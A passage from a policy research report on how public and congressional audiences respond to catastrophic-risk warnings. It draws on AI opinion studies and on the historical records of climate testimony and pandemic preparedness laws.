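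In the first round of focus groups, participants supported all six proposals in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, a way for companies to switch off AI in a crisis, and stronger export controls on chips. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

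### Concern, support and action

The studies agree more than they seem to, because they measured different things.

| Study | Date | What it measured | Result for extinction or fear messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger | 2023 or 2024 | Perceived risk and support for policies | Raised both |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Published April 2025 | Concern about future and present harms | Raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms |
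| Trippenbach and colleagues | October 2025 | Which messages people found most compelling | Last of six themes |
| Social Change Lab | March 2026 | Willingness to act | Last of 11 arguments |
| Engagious | July and August 2026 | Reactions in focus groups | Executives' warnings failed with conservatives, while a real incident helped |

Someone can think extinction is fairly likely and do nothing about it. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said it was somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts this with the 85% of chatbot users in the same survey who found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. The two answers are compatible, but a majority that expected to die in a pandemic would probably behave very differently, so many of these people may not hold the belief very firmly.

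Concern is also a poor guide to which issue will move people to act. In Social Change Lab's trial, environmental harm did most to make people willing to act. Job losses, which people mention most often without prompting, ranked well below it. Early in 2026, the Contentious Politics of AI Network's newsletter, *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), reported that the lab had found AI-enabled warfare to be the greatest source of concern about AI, and inferred from this that warfare was the issue most likely to cause protests. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, jobs were the top theme. Participants cared a lot about them but saw retraining as their own responsibility, so they rarely thought of asking the government to do something.

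A person deciding whether to act also has to believe that acting will help. Research on fear appeals suggests that frightening messages work better when people believe this, but extinction warnings usually give the public little reason to. It is much harder to see how signing a petition would stop companies from building superintelligence than how a resident could stop a data center by going to a council meeting.

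Support for regulation is easier to get, because saying yes in a survey commits people to nothing. It seems to depend partly on what people think of existing rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyzed survey responses about AI with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others. Whether people thought current EU regulation was appropriate was one of the strongest predictors of whether they wanted legal requirements. This is a correlation, and people who favor regulation in general may be quicker to find the existing rules inadequate. But it suggests that a speaker could raise support by showing that no law covers a danger, without convincing anyone that the danger is more likely.

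All of these studies came before September 2026, when warnings from inside the leading AI companies drew far more public attention to extinction risk, so some of the results may already be out of date. People who have heard the warning many times probably have less room to become more concerned, but the idea may also seem less strange now, which could make it better at moving people to act. Rankings can change with the news even over short periods. In Social Change Lab's trial, anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the week when a scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok peaked. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either ranking since September.

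### Does a warning cost the speaker trust?

Scientists often worry that they will lose credibility if they argue for a policy. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, tested this on 1,235 Americans. Each person read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. The mildest only reported a finding, while the strongest called for a particular policy.

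The scientist's credibility was about equally high in five of the six groups and lower only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, which is also a specific policy, did not reduce his credibility. None of the statements had a detectable effect on trust in climate scientists as a group. But with about 200 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller loss of trust.

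A larger experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that a scientist's credibility depends more on which policy they advocate than on whether they advocate one. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, showed 2,453 Americans statements by a scientist on flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather. Some statements only gave information, while others also proposed a controversial or uncontroversial solution. Proposing a solution sometimes raised the scientist's credibility and in one case lowered it. The effect depended largely on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

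Taking sides between parties is riskier. In 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told a random selection of Americans about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less and scientists in general somewhat less. They were also less likely to request *Nature*'s articles on vaccines when offered them. Biden supporters' trust barely changed.

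These experiments tested the effects of advocacy, but a scientist can describe a terrifying danger without proposing any law. Other studies have tested whether frightening claims put listeners off. The best known is *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011), in which 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is fair, the dire version increased doubt about global warming. Feinberg and Willer argue that the prospect of innocent children suffering conflicts with that belief, and that some people resolve the conflict by rejecting the science.

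In a second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences suggesting that the world is either just or unjust, then watched alarming videos about the climate. Those given the "just" sentences became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Campaigners have often cited this research as a reason to avoid messages of doom. The evidence is weak support for such broad advice, because both samples were small and the backlash depended on what people believed about fairness.

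A much larger study, on climate change, did not find a general backlash, but as in the AI studies, the best message depended on the outcome, and alarm worked better for some purposes than others. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. "Doom and gloom" information about the climate, meant to produce negative emotions, increased willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, but by less than 3%. None of the 11 interventions increased the effort people put into a task that would pay for planting trees, and several reduced it.

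There is little evidence on how AI warnings affect trust in the people who give them. Roniger's readers found the fear article less credible than the hope article, but they were judging an article, not a person. Conservatives in the focus groups were unconvinced by Musk, Altman and Amodei, who lead companies that build AI, and they might respond differently to a professor. Researchers could test this by repeating Kotcher's experiment with a fictional AI scientist who warns of job losses, a biological attack or extinction, each with and without a proposed law. Participants could rate the scientist's honesty and competence.

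Until someone does this, the climate research suggests that an AI researcher who testifies for incident reporting or safety tests probably won't lose much public trust. A call to ban superintelligence could be riskier because, like building nuclear plants, it is a proposal that many listeners have reasons to dislike. And if one party becomes identified with the issue, a researcher who appears to take its side could lose the trust of the other party's voters, as *Nature* did.

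### From the public to legislators

Members of Congress differ from survey participants in ways that could make extinction warnings either more or less effective.

Extinction may rank so low as a reason to act because ordinary people can do little about it except sign a petition or write a letter. Legislators have much more power, since they can introduce bills. If a sense of helplessness is the public's main obstacle, extinction warnings may work better on legislators than these rankings suggest.

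Averages can also be misleading when only a few people need to be convinced. Suppose an argument bores 90 senators but alarms the other ten enough to make it their cause. It would do badly in a ranking like that of Trippenbach and colleagues, yet it could lead those ten to introduce several bills, even if they couldn't pass them. Roniger's fear article showed a little of this pattern. It more than quadrupled the share of readers at the very top of the risk scale, though more than 90% of readers were still below the top.

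Legislators also hear opposing arguments, whereas survey participants typically read one message with no rebuttal. A witness who warns of extinction may sit beside someone who disagrees, and lobbyists can visit the member's office the next day. An effect measured minutes after someone reads an article may not last through weeks of competing arguments. Members must also consider their party, their donors and employers in their district, which survey participants don't have to weigh.

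The effect of extinction warnings may also depend on how much listeners already know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. Among the 89 people surveyed before and after, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them.

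These people chose to attend, and there was no comparison group. The pattern is still plausible, since a beginner learns more in one evening than an expert does. It suggests that extinction warnings would have had the most effect on legislators in 2023, when few had thought about the subject, and would have less effect on members who have since sat through many briefings.

Public opinion can also influence legislators indirectly. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when most voters pay little attention to an issue, lobbyists and officials largely decide what happens, so campaigners need to make more voters care. If they are right, the low ranking of extinction would matter even if every member of Congress privately took the threat seriously, because few constituents would be asking them to vote on it.

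A British climate campaign provides rare evidence on this link. In November 2025, ten experts briefed more than 1,200 politicians and other leaders in Westminster on the dangers of climate change and nature loss. Since spring 2026, local groups have shown a 50-minute film with extracts from the briefing, usually followed by a discussion. *How the People’s Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026), a study of the screenings by the British climate research centre CAST, reports that the share of attendees who were extremely worried about climate change rose from 68% to 83%.

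Also, 74% of people who answered the survey more than two hours after an event began said they would contact a politician, compared with 59% of those who answered within 80 minutes. The discussion may have caused the difference, or the keenest people may simply have stayed longest.

CAST also compared constituencies and found that each earlier screening was associated with 17% higher odds that the local member of Parliament would sign the campaign's call for action in a given week. Five screenings therefore went with roughly double the odds. The screenings may not have caused this difference, because local groups are more likely to organise them where voters already care about the climate, and members representing those voters have more reason to sign anyway.

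## The climate record: hearings since 1988 and the laws that followed

Scientists have been warning Congress about climate change for decades, so the climate record can show long-term effects that a survey experiment cannot. Congressional attention surged within a year of a famous hearing in 1988, but Congress took 34 years to pass a large climate law and cut much of it back three years later.

### Hansen's testimony

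On June 23, 1988, James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified before the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Much of the country was in severe drought, and Washington reached 99°F (37°C), a record for the date according to Time. In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) told senators that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began. He attributed the warming to the greenhouse effect, in which carbon dioxide and other gases trap heat near the surface, and said it was already making heat waves more likely.

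The world had warmed by about 0.4°C relative to the 1950 to 1980 average, and he put the probability of a chance warming that large at about 1%, so he was 99% confident that the warming trend was real. He claimed "a high degree of confidence" that the greenhouse effect was the cause but gave no number. He also said that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect.

Other people soon attached the 99% to bigger claims. A news report from the time, republished by the Associated Press (2018), said there was only a 1% chance that Hansen was wrong about the cause of the warming, though it correctly reported his comments on the drought. Twenty years later, Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* said he was 99% certain that pollution was already warming the Earth and "causing droughts and heat waves". His best-known line, that it was time to "stop waffling", is not in his oral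 statement. According to the magazine, he said it to reporters as he left. If an AI researcher gives legislators a probability for one claim, some listeners will probably apply it to a more frightening one.

### How colleagues received it

Many atmospheric scientists were angry about things Hansen hadn't said. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, told a House subcommittee about the reaction in May 1989. He wrote in *Global Warming* that many colleagues had not seen Hansen's exact words and believed press reports that he blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect. When other researchers calculated that unusually cold water in the Pacific may have contributed to the drought, newspapers treated this as a refutation. Even Schneider, who was defending Hansen, mistakenly applied Hansen's 99% figure to the greenhouse cause.

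Critics also attacked the temperature record. Cities had grown up around many thermometers, which made the readings too high. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia, wrote in the Washington Post that there might have been no global warming to speak of over the previous century. Schneider replied that the correction was too small to support that claim. If the error in the US figures applied to the whole world, Hansen's estimate of the century's warming would fall from about 0.8°C to 0.5°C. By September, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1989) was collecting headlines such as "High Cost of Greenhouse Hysteria".

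Some of the disagreement was justified. Hansen turned out to be right, but it was reasonable for colleagues to want more data in 1988. Schneider thought scientists would need another decade, or possibly two, to be sure they had detected the greenhouse effect in the temperature record. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, took a similar view in its first report in 1990. Dunlap and McCright write in *The Climate Change Denial Campaign* that this report largely confirmed Hansen's testimony. That is fair for what he said about the warming and its danger, but not for his claim to have detected the cause. The IPCC did not report a "discernible human influence" on the climate until 1995.

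Hansen also came under pressure from the White House. The climate history blog All Our Yesterdays (*June 2, 1989*, 2022) reports that in May 1989 Senator Al Gore revealed that the president's budget office had tried to silence Hansen. Hansen (2024) writes that the office replaced part of his testimony, including a statement that some ways of slowing the growth of carbon dioxide made economic sense regardless of the greenhouse effect. Federal officials' testimony to Congress may therefore not entirely reflect their own views.

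### From attention to law

*Utilization of Science-Based Information on Climate Change in Decision Making* (Vedlitz, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010) counts two congressional hearings on climate change from 1969 to 1984. There were three in 1987, eight in 1988 and 21 in 1989, then about eight a year until 2006.

Hansen probably deserves some of the credit for the jump, but so do the drought and the heat. In *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969–2005*, Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz (2011) studied what drives attention, using a statistical model that predicts each trend from the earlier values of all of them. They found that attention generally increased with new scientific findings, major international events and worsening climate indicators, including carbon dioxide levels and extreme weather in the US, though the effects differed between Congress and the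 news media. The timing of testimony may therefore matter a great deal, even though witnesses have very little control over it.

Members of Congress sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide within weeks of Hansen's testimony, according to Columbia Magazine. None became law. These are the main measures Congress did vote on:

| Date | Measure | Vote | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Global Change Research Act | Senate 100–0 | Became law, creating a research programme and regular national assessments |
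| October 1992 | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | Senate consent, no recorded vote | Ratified, with no binding limits on emissions |
| July 25, 1997 | Byrd-Hagel resolution | Senate 95–0 | Warned the president against a treaty that exempted developing countries |
| June 26, 2009 | American Clean Energy and Security Act | House 219–212 | Died without a Senate vote |
| August 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act | Senate 51–50, House 220–207 | Became law, with large subsidies for clean energy |
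| July 2025 | One Big Beautiful Bill Act | Senate 51–50, House 218–214 | Became law, ending or shortening many of those subsidies |

Senators readily agreed on measures that cost little. The 1990 act funded research and imposed no regulations. The 1992 convention set a goal of keeping greenhouse gases at a safe level but let each country decide how to meet it. Senators stopped agreeing when a proposal would have made Americans pay more for energy.

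The Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution a little over four months before countries met in Kyoto to negotiate binding limits. It said the Senate would not approve a treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries, or that seriously harmed the US economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 anyway but never submitted it to the Senate. George W. Bush promised during his campaign to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. He abandoned the pledge less than two months after taking office because it was too expensive, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

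The 2009 bill would have set a declining limit on emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, a system known as cap and trade. Forty-four House Democrats voted against it and eight Republicans voted for it. In the Senate, Republicans unanimously refused to support any version of cap and trade, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Naming the Problem*, and Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010.

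Democrats designed the Inflation Reduction Act to avoid both obstacles. It offered tax credits and grants, worth roughly $370 billion by estimates at the time, instead of capping emissions. It also passed the Senate under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. One of its few penalties was a charge on oil and gas companies that released too much methane.

Subsidies were also easy to take away. The 2025 law ended tax credits for electric cars that September, set early deadlines for wind and solar projects, and postponed the methane charge until 2034. The Trump administration also dismissed the scientists who were writing the next national assessment under the 1990 act. In January 2026 the president ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 convention. In February the Environmental Protection Agency revoked the basis for its emission limits for cars, a 2009 finding that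 greenhouse gases endanger public health.

Brulle and Aronczyk (2019), in *Environmental Countermovements*, counted over 600 congressional hearings and hundreds of bills on climate change, and concluded that no meaningful action had resulted. Their count must use a broader definition than that of Vedlitz and colleagues, who found 168 hearings up to 2006. On either count, hearings were a poor predictor of new laws.

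### Who got to testify

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994. In *Defeating Kyoto*, McCright and Dunlap (2003) examined whether this victory gave scientists who doubted human-caused warming more of a platform. They identified five prominent sceptics, including Michaels, and looked for them among 287 testimonies at 37 hearings between 1990 and 1997. Four of the five had been fellows of, or advisers to, conservative think tanks.

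From 1995 on, the five sceptics gave about as many testimonies as all the mainstream natural scientists combined (not counting government administrators or scientists from environmental groups). The main reason was that Congress heard from far fewer mainstream scientists, who gave 34 of the 71 testimonies in 1992 and only one of 26 in 1997. The sceptics gave seven testimonies in the five years before the majority changed and six in the three years after.

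Two natural scientists testified at the congressional climate hearings in 1997, and one of them was a sceptic. That one sceptic would have been enough to give a legislator who followed every hearing a very misleading picture of the field, because most researchers accepted that people were warming the planet.

The change of majority does not fully explain the fall in mainstream scientists' share, which began in 1992. Sceptics already gave a quarter of natural scientists' testimonies in 1994, when Democrats still chaired the committees. After 1994 there were only about three hearings a year, so one or two invitations could change the percentages a lot.

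Statements by members of the new majority are better evidence of its attitude. In 1995 a House subcommittee held hearings on whether scientists had distorted research on ozone, global warming and dioxins. When a Democrat asked John Doolittle, a California Republican, which peer-reviewed papers supported his doubts about ozone depletion, he replied that he would not get involved in "a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents".

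McCright and Dunlap also argue that the conservative movement was a major reason the United States never ratified Kyoto. The Byrd-Hagel vote counts against this explanation, because every Democrat who voted supported the resolution. Senators could accept its conditions, which concerned developing countries and economic harm, without doubting the science. Industry representatives and their allies gave 14 of the 26 testimonies that year, and their warnings about costs may have mattered more than the lone sceptic's testimony.

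Vedlitz and colleagues coded 955 testimonies to Congress from 1969 to 2006. About three-quarters supported action to slow climate change or adapt to it, and only 7% opposed action or defended existing policy. Among scientists who took a position, 83% said warming was under way and 75% said people were at least partly responsible. Congress still did not pass a climate law until 2022, so the weight of testimony did not decide policy.

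### What the parties disagreed about

Climate change became a partisan issue over time. Egan and Mullin write in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* that Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned when the subject first drew political attention. In the early 1980s, Gore led House hearings against the Reagan administration's cuts to climate research, and the government partly reversed the cuts, according to AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*.

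In *Where Does Political Polarization Come From?*, Fisher, Waggle and Leifeld (2012) tried to find out what had come to divide Congress over climate change. They read the formal statements of witnesses and members at 71 hearings from 2005 to 2008, and coded whether each speaker agreed or disagreed with claims about science and policy. Republicans controlled Congress for the first two years and Democrats for the last two.

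The share of relevant statements rejecting human-caused climate change fell from about 23% to 11%. Disagreement about the economics was much greater. In the first two years, 64% of statements on the economic effects of regulating carbon dioxide said it would do harm, and in the last two years 42% still did. Barack Obama, then a senator from Illinois, warned of harm to his state's coal industry. Fisher and colleagues conclude that Congress was moving towards agreement on the science and that the real dispute was over economics and policy.

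The second half of this conclusion is more convincing than the first. When Democrats took control, Republican members' share of the speakers fell from 24% to 5% and business groups' share fell from about 20% to 14%, while the shares of environmental groups and scientists rose. Some of the apparent agreement must have come from this change in who was speaking. But the dispute over costs remained large even though Democratic chairs had chosen most of the speakers. Fisher, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Polarizing Climate Politics in America*, later found strong polarisation over the type of policy and the federal government's role.

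Leifeld and Fisher (*Up and Down With… Polarisation?*, 2025) studied 1,150 later testimonies and found that polarisation rose and fell instead of growing steadily. Their measure was highest when speakers formed two large camps of equal size that agreed internally and opposed each other. It peaked in the summer of 2015, during the fight over President Obama's Clean Power Plan, a rule to cut power plants' emissions. It was low when the IPCC published its reports in 2013 and 2014 and when a typhoon devastated the Philippines.

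Leifeld and Fisher think politicians stir up division when an event gives them an opponent to blame. The pattern fits this explanation, but they matched peaks in polarisation to events by eye. They also counted the Paris climate agreement, which came during a polarised period, as a domestic event because of Obama's role in it. If they had counted it as international, the contrast between domestic and international events would have been weaker.

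If they are right, warnings about AI may stay fairly bipartisan until one party's president or leaders adopt a costly rule. Agreement among members at a hearing with no bill would then be weak evidence of how they will vote on one.

### Did scientists exaggerate?

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists, whom critics often accuse of alarmism, tended instead to "err on the side of least drama". They compared IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models had simulated, and IPCC projections left out greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost might release.

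Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for undramatic ones. Fear of attack may make them more cautious still. Critics often quoted Schneider as saying that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios", but left out the end of the passage, where he hoped scientists could be both effective and honest.

There is good evidence that some projections were too low, but the reason is less certain. Models may have missed melting ice because researchers did not understand ice sheets well, not because they were reluctant to make dramatic claims. Brysse and colleagues also acknowledge that the IPCC's first report predicted more warming than occurred. Their co-author Michael Oppenheimer had a long-standing interest in the question, having testified alongside Hansen in 1988 for an environmental group (*Testimony of Dr. Michael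 Oppenheimer*).

Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, disputed a similar claim in a newspaper article, writing that scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s, as reported in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*. That can be true of temperature even if projections of sea level were too low. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* argues that the climate movement denied uncertainty when it should have used it as a reason to act. Campaigners could have been overconfident even if scientific assessments were cautious.

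Individual witnesses can also be too pessimistic. Schneider told the House in 1989 that warming of several degrees within 50 years was "a better-than-even bet". The world has warmed by roughly one degree since, and 13 of the 50 years remain. The IPCC's caution came from a large group that had to agree on a text, whereas most estimates of extinction risk from AI are one person's judgment. Brysse and colleagues' findings are therefore a weak reason to assume that AI researchers understate the danger.

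### How far the comparison with AI goes

Hansen could show senators a century of temperature readings. AI researchers can show that systems are becoming more capable and sometimes behave badly in tests, but they can't measure a trend in the probability of extinction. They also disagree about that probability much more than climate scientists in the late 1990s disagreed about warming. A panel of one worried and one unworried AI researcher might therefore represent the field reasonably well, whereas a similar panel on climate in 1997 did not.

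Better evidence of AI risk would help, but the climate record suggests it would not be enough. Votes became closer between 1990 and 2009 even as scientists became more certain. Members who accepted the science could still object to what a bill would cost.

Industry's position also differs. Fossil fuel companies, whose main product caused the problem, organised with their allies against emission limits through groups such as the Global Climate Coalition. Some AI companies have asked for rules, which ought to make a law easier to pass. But business was never completely united on climate. Fisher and colleagues found companies on both sides of the argument over regulating carbon dioxide. The AI companies' support is also not dependable, as Altman's reversal on licensing showed.

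Senators supported the Byrd-Hagel resolution because they did not want to restrain American industry while China remained free to grow, and members of Congress now say much the same about AI. A proposal that binds only American companies will probably meet this objection however worried members are about AI, so witnesses who want strict limits need to address what other countries would do.

The climate law that Congress finally passed paid people to replace coal with solar power, which made it attractive to the companies and districts that received the money. That approach is harder to copy for AI. Congress can also pay for AI safety research and testing, but neither would stop a company from building a dangerous system.

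Timing may be the most important difference between the climate and AI warnings. Emissions accumulate slowly, so the Inflation Reduction Act can still prevent some of the damage even though it passed 34 years after the 1988 warning. Amodei's 2023 warning about biological attacks concerned a risk only two or three years away. If warnings like that are even roughly right about the timing, a law that took 34 years would come far too late.

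## The pandemic record: warnings, hearings and preparedness laws since 1976

Pandemic experts have warned Congress about a series of outbreaks. Some spread and some did not, so the record shows what happens to experts after both correct and mistaken warnings. Congress has usually provided funding while an outbreak was in the news but has seldom continued it after the outbreak ended.

### Swine flu in 1976

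In January 1976, Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began falling ill, and one died after an overnight hike. Most of the flu cases involved a common strain, but in February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in four recruits, including the man who had died. Experts thought a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and people under 50 had no specific immunity to it. By March, investigators had found 13 sick men and signs of infection in up to 500 recruits, but no evidence that the virus was spreading between people anywhere else.

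Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, used official files and interviews to reconstruct the government's response and describe how the possibility of a pandemic became a forecast within five days.

On March 10, the CDC's outside advisers on vaccines agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most later said they had privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but they did not argue over these numbers at the meeting because they considered them personal judgments. On March 13, the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memo that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility" and noted how many people the related 1918 virus had killed. Two days later, after meeting Sencer, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director: "The projections are that this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976."

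Mathews had apparently doubled the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled. He had also merged two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. If the chance of each was 2% and the two were independent, the chance of both was 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500.

The exact odds may not have mattered much to Mathews. When he asked for the probability, an official told him it was unknown, which he took to mean greater than zero. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the government had done nothing because the risk was only 2% or 5%.

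One adviser, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, had asked on March 10 what evidence would lead the government to store the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, but nobody answered. In his memo, Sencer treated manufacture and mass vaccination as one decision, "go or no go", with a deadline two weeks away. On March 24, President Gerald Ford asked a room of experts for a show of hands on the program, and all of them supported it. One later regretted not telling him to wait until the threat was clearer. Ford announced the same day that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

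Four congressional subcommittees held hearings. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, testified at all of them. Both Ford's staff and the Democratic chairmen trusted Cooper. Congress approved the exact amount requested, and Ford signed the bill 22 days after his announcement. The witnesses had an unusually easy case to make because the remedy was familiar, there was an agency to run the programme and the price was modest.

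Congress was slower to help with a second problem, insurers' reluctance to cover the vaccine's manufacturers against lawsuits. A bill to protect the companies stalled. In late July, people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began dying of an unidentified disease, and the outbreak became national news in early August. Laboratories soon ruled out swine flu (the illness became known as Legionnaires' disease), but fear of the outbreak still led Congress to pass the liability bill within days.

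### What the false alarm cost

Vaccination began on October 1. In November, a doctor reported that a recently vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare condition that can cause paralysis. According to *In the Age of Bioterrorism, an Affair to Remember* (2016), he suspected the vaccine only because he had misunderstood a training tape, but he turned out to be right. Later research put the risk at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The government suspended the programme on December 16, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

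A summary of Neustadt and Fineberg's report describes "a progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities". Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small, though nobody had good information about it. But doctors, journalists and members of Congress remembered the programme as a "fiasco" or a "disaster". A year later, Sencer had lost his job, and some of the officials involved still flushed when they talked about the programme.

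For an expert who wants to testify again, losing the trust of legislators and journalists may be worse than losing the public's, because legislators choose the witnesses.

The 1976 warning was defensible, since even a small chance of a severe pandemic could justify spending $135 million on vaccine. The programme's monitoring system was also good enough to track the side effect. Neustadt and Fineberg mainly fault the officials for being overconfident, deciding more than they had to, and making no plans to reconsider. If the experts had stated their odds and said what would make them stop, they could have explained, when no epidemic came, that this had always been the most likely outcome.

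Health officials faced similar criticism in 2009, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a different swine flu that proved milder than many had feared. Inside Story reported that two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, blamed the "ballyhoo" on WHO's rigid pandemic plans. They argued that WHO had recently dropped the requirement that a pandemic virus cause severe disease.

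### Bird flu and the 2006 act

By 2005, a strain of bird flu in Asia had killed about half the people known to have caught it, though it rarely passed from person to person. In late August, Hurricane Katrina showed how badly the federal government could handle an emergency. A month later, the Senate voted to add nearly $4 billion for flu preparations to a defense spending bill, before the president had asked for any money.

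On November 1, 2005, President George W. Bush requested $7.1 billion, mostly for vaccines and antiviral drugs. His health secretary, Michael Leavitt, defended the plan at hearings that month. Congress provided $3.8 billion in December and another $2.3 billion the following June, in total 86% of the request.

In December 2006, Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which put the health department in charge of the medical side of federal emergency response. It also created an authority, BARDA, to pay for late-stage development of vaccines and treatments that have little commercial market. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) traces the law to the September 11 attacks, the 2005 hurricanes, and a bird flu scare that led to assessments that state and local health departments were unprepared. *Never Forget. Always Prepare*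 (2026), published by ASPR, the agency that now leads this work, describes the act as combining reforms from two earlier laws that followed the attacks.

Bird flu did not become a pandemic either, yet few people remember the 2005 response as a fiasco, likely in part because the government bought supplies and production capacity without vaccinating the whole population. Alexander had raised a similar option in 1976. An unused stockpile wastes money but causes no side effects, and much of what Congress paid for was useful against other strains.

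### Accurate warnings before COVID-19

Experts continued to warn that a pandemic was coming. In 2015, a bipartisan panel led by former senator Joe Lieberman and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge published *A National Blueprint for Biodefense*, with 33 recommendations. In January 2019, the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the United States remained vulnerable to the next flu pandemic or other large outbreak.

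Congress acted on some of this advice, ordering the executive branch to write a national biodefense strategy. It also renewed the 2006 act twice, each time adding provisions that reflected the latest outbreak. The 2013 renewal followed a flu pandemic that had mainly affected children, so it covered children's medical needs in emergencies. The 2019 renewal followed Ebola and Zika and added programmes on infectious disease. President Trump signed it on June 24, 2019 (medical colleges' association, *President Signs PAHPA Reauthorization*), about six months before the first reports of COVID-19.

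Steady funding was harder to get. Federal grants to prepare hospitals fell by almost half between 2003 and 2019. The national stockpile gave out most of its N95 masks during the 2009 pandemic and never fully replaced them. Hospitals ran short of masks in March 2020, even though the United States had renewed its preparedness law and adopted a biodefense strategy.

More money might not have been enough. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index, an expert assessment of 195 countries, ranked the United States first in preparedness. More than a million Americans later died of COVID-19. Experts had correctly warned of the danger but were much less reliable at predicting which countries would cope with it.

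### Laws after COVID-19

Congress spent trillions of dollars on COVID-19 and its economic effects but much less on preparing for the next pandemic. In 2022, President Biden asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future biological threats, but Congress provided far less.

That December, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of a large spending bill. The Act mostly wrote into law what agencies were already doing, giving a permanent legal basis to some programmes they had set up during the crisis, including work on supply chains. It also created a White House office for pandemic policy. Negotiators dropped a proposed independent commission to investigate the origins of COVID-19 and the government's response.

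The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law the same month as part of the annual defense policy bill. Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had introduced it in June. The act requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate, every ten years, an assessment of risks that could cause human extinction or seriously set back civilisation over the next 30 years. It also calls for plans to protect civilians if such a disaster happens.

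Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, carried out the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). It covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and AI. The researchers concluded that AI could make several of the other dangers worse and might cause people to lose control over their own future.

Federal law thus includes a claim that AI could cause extinction, but only as a subject for study. The act places no duties on AI companies. Testimony from the AI witnesses of 2023 could not have influenced the act, which became law less than a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT and months before Altman's first Senate hearing. COVID-19 is a more likely influence, because it had just shown Congress that a rare global disaster could happen.

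### Where the preparedness act stands in 2026

Many provisions of the preparedness act expired in September 2023, and Congress has not renewed it in full. Most of these were authorizations, which approve a programme and suggest a budget. The money comes from separate appropriations laws, and Congress has continued to fund several of the programmes without a current authorization, so the lapse has caused uncertainty more than closures.

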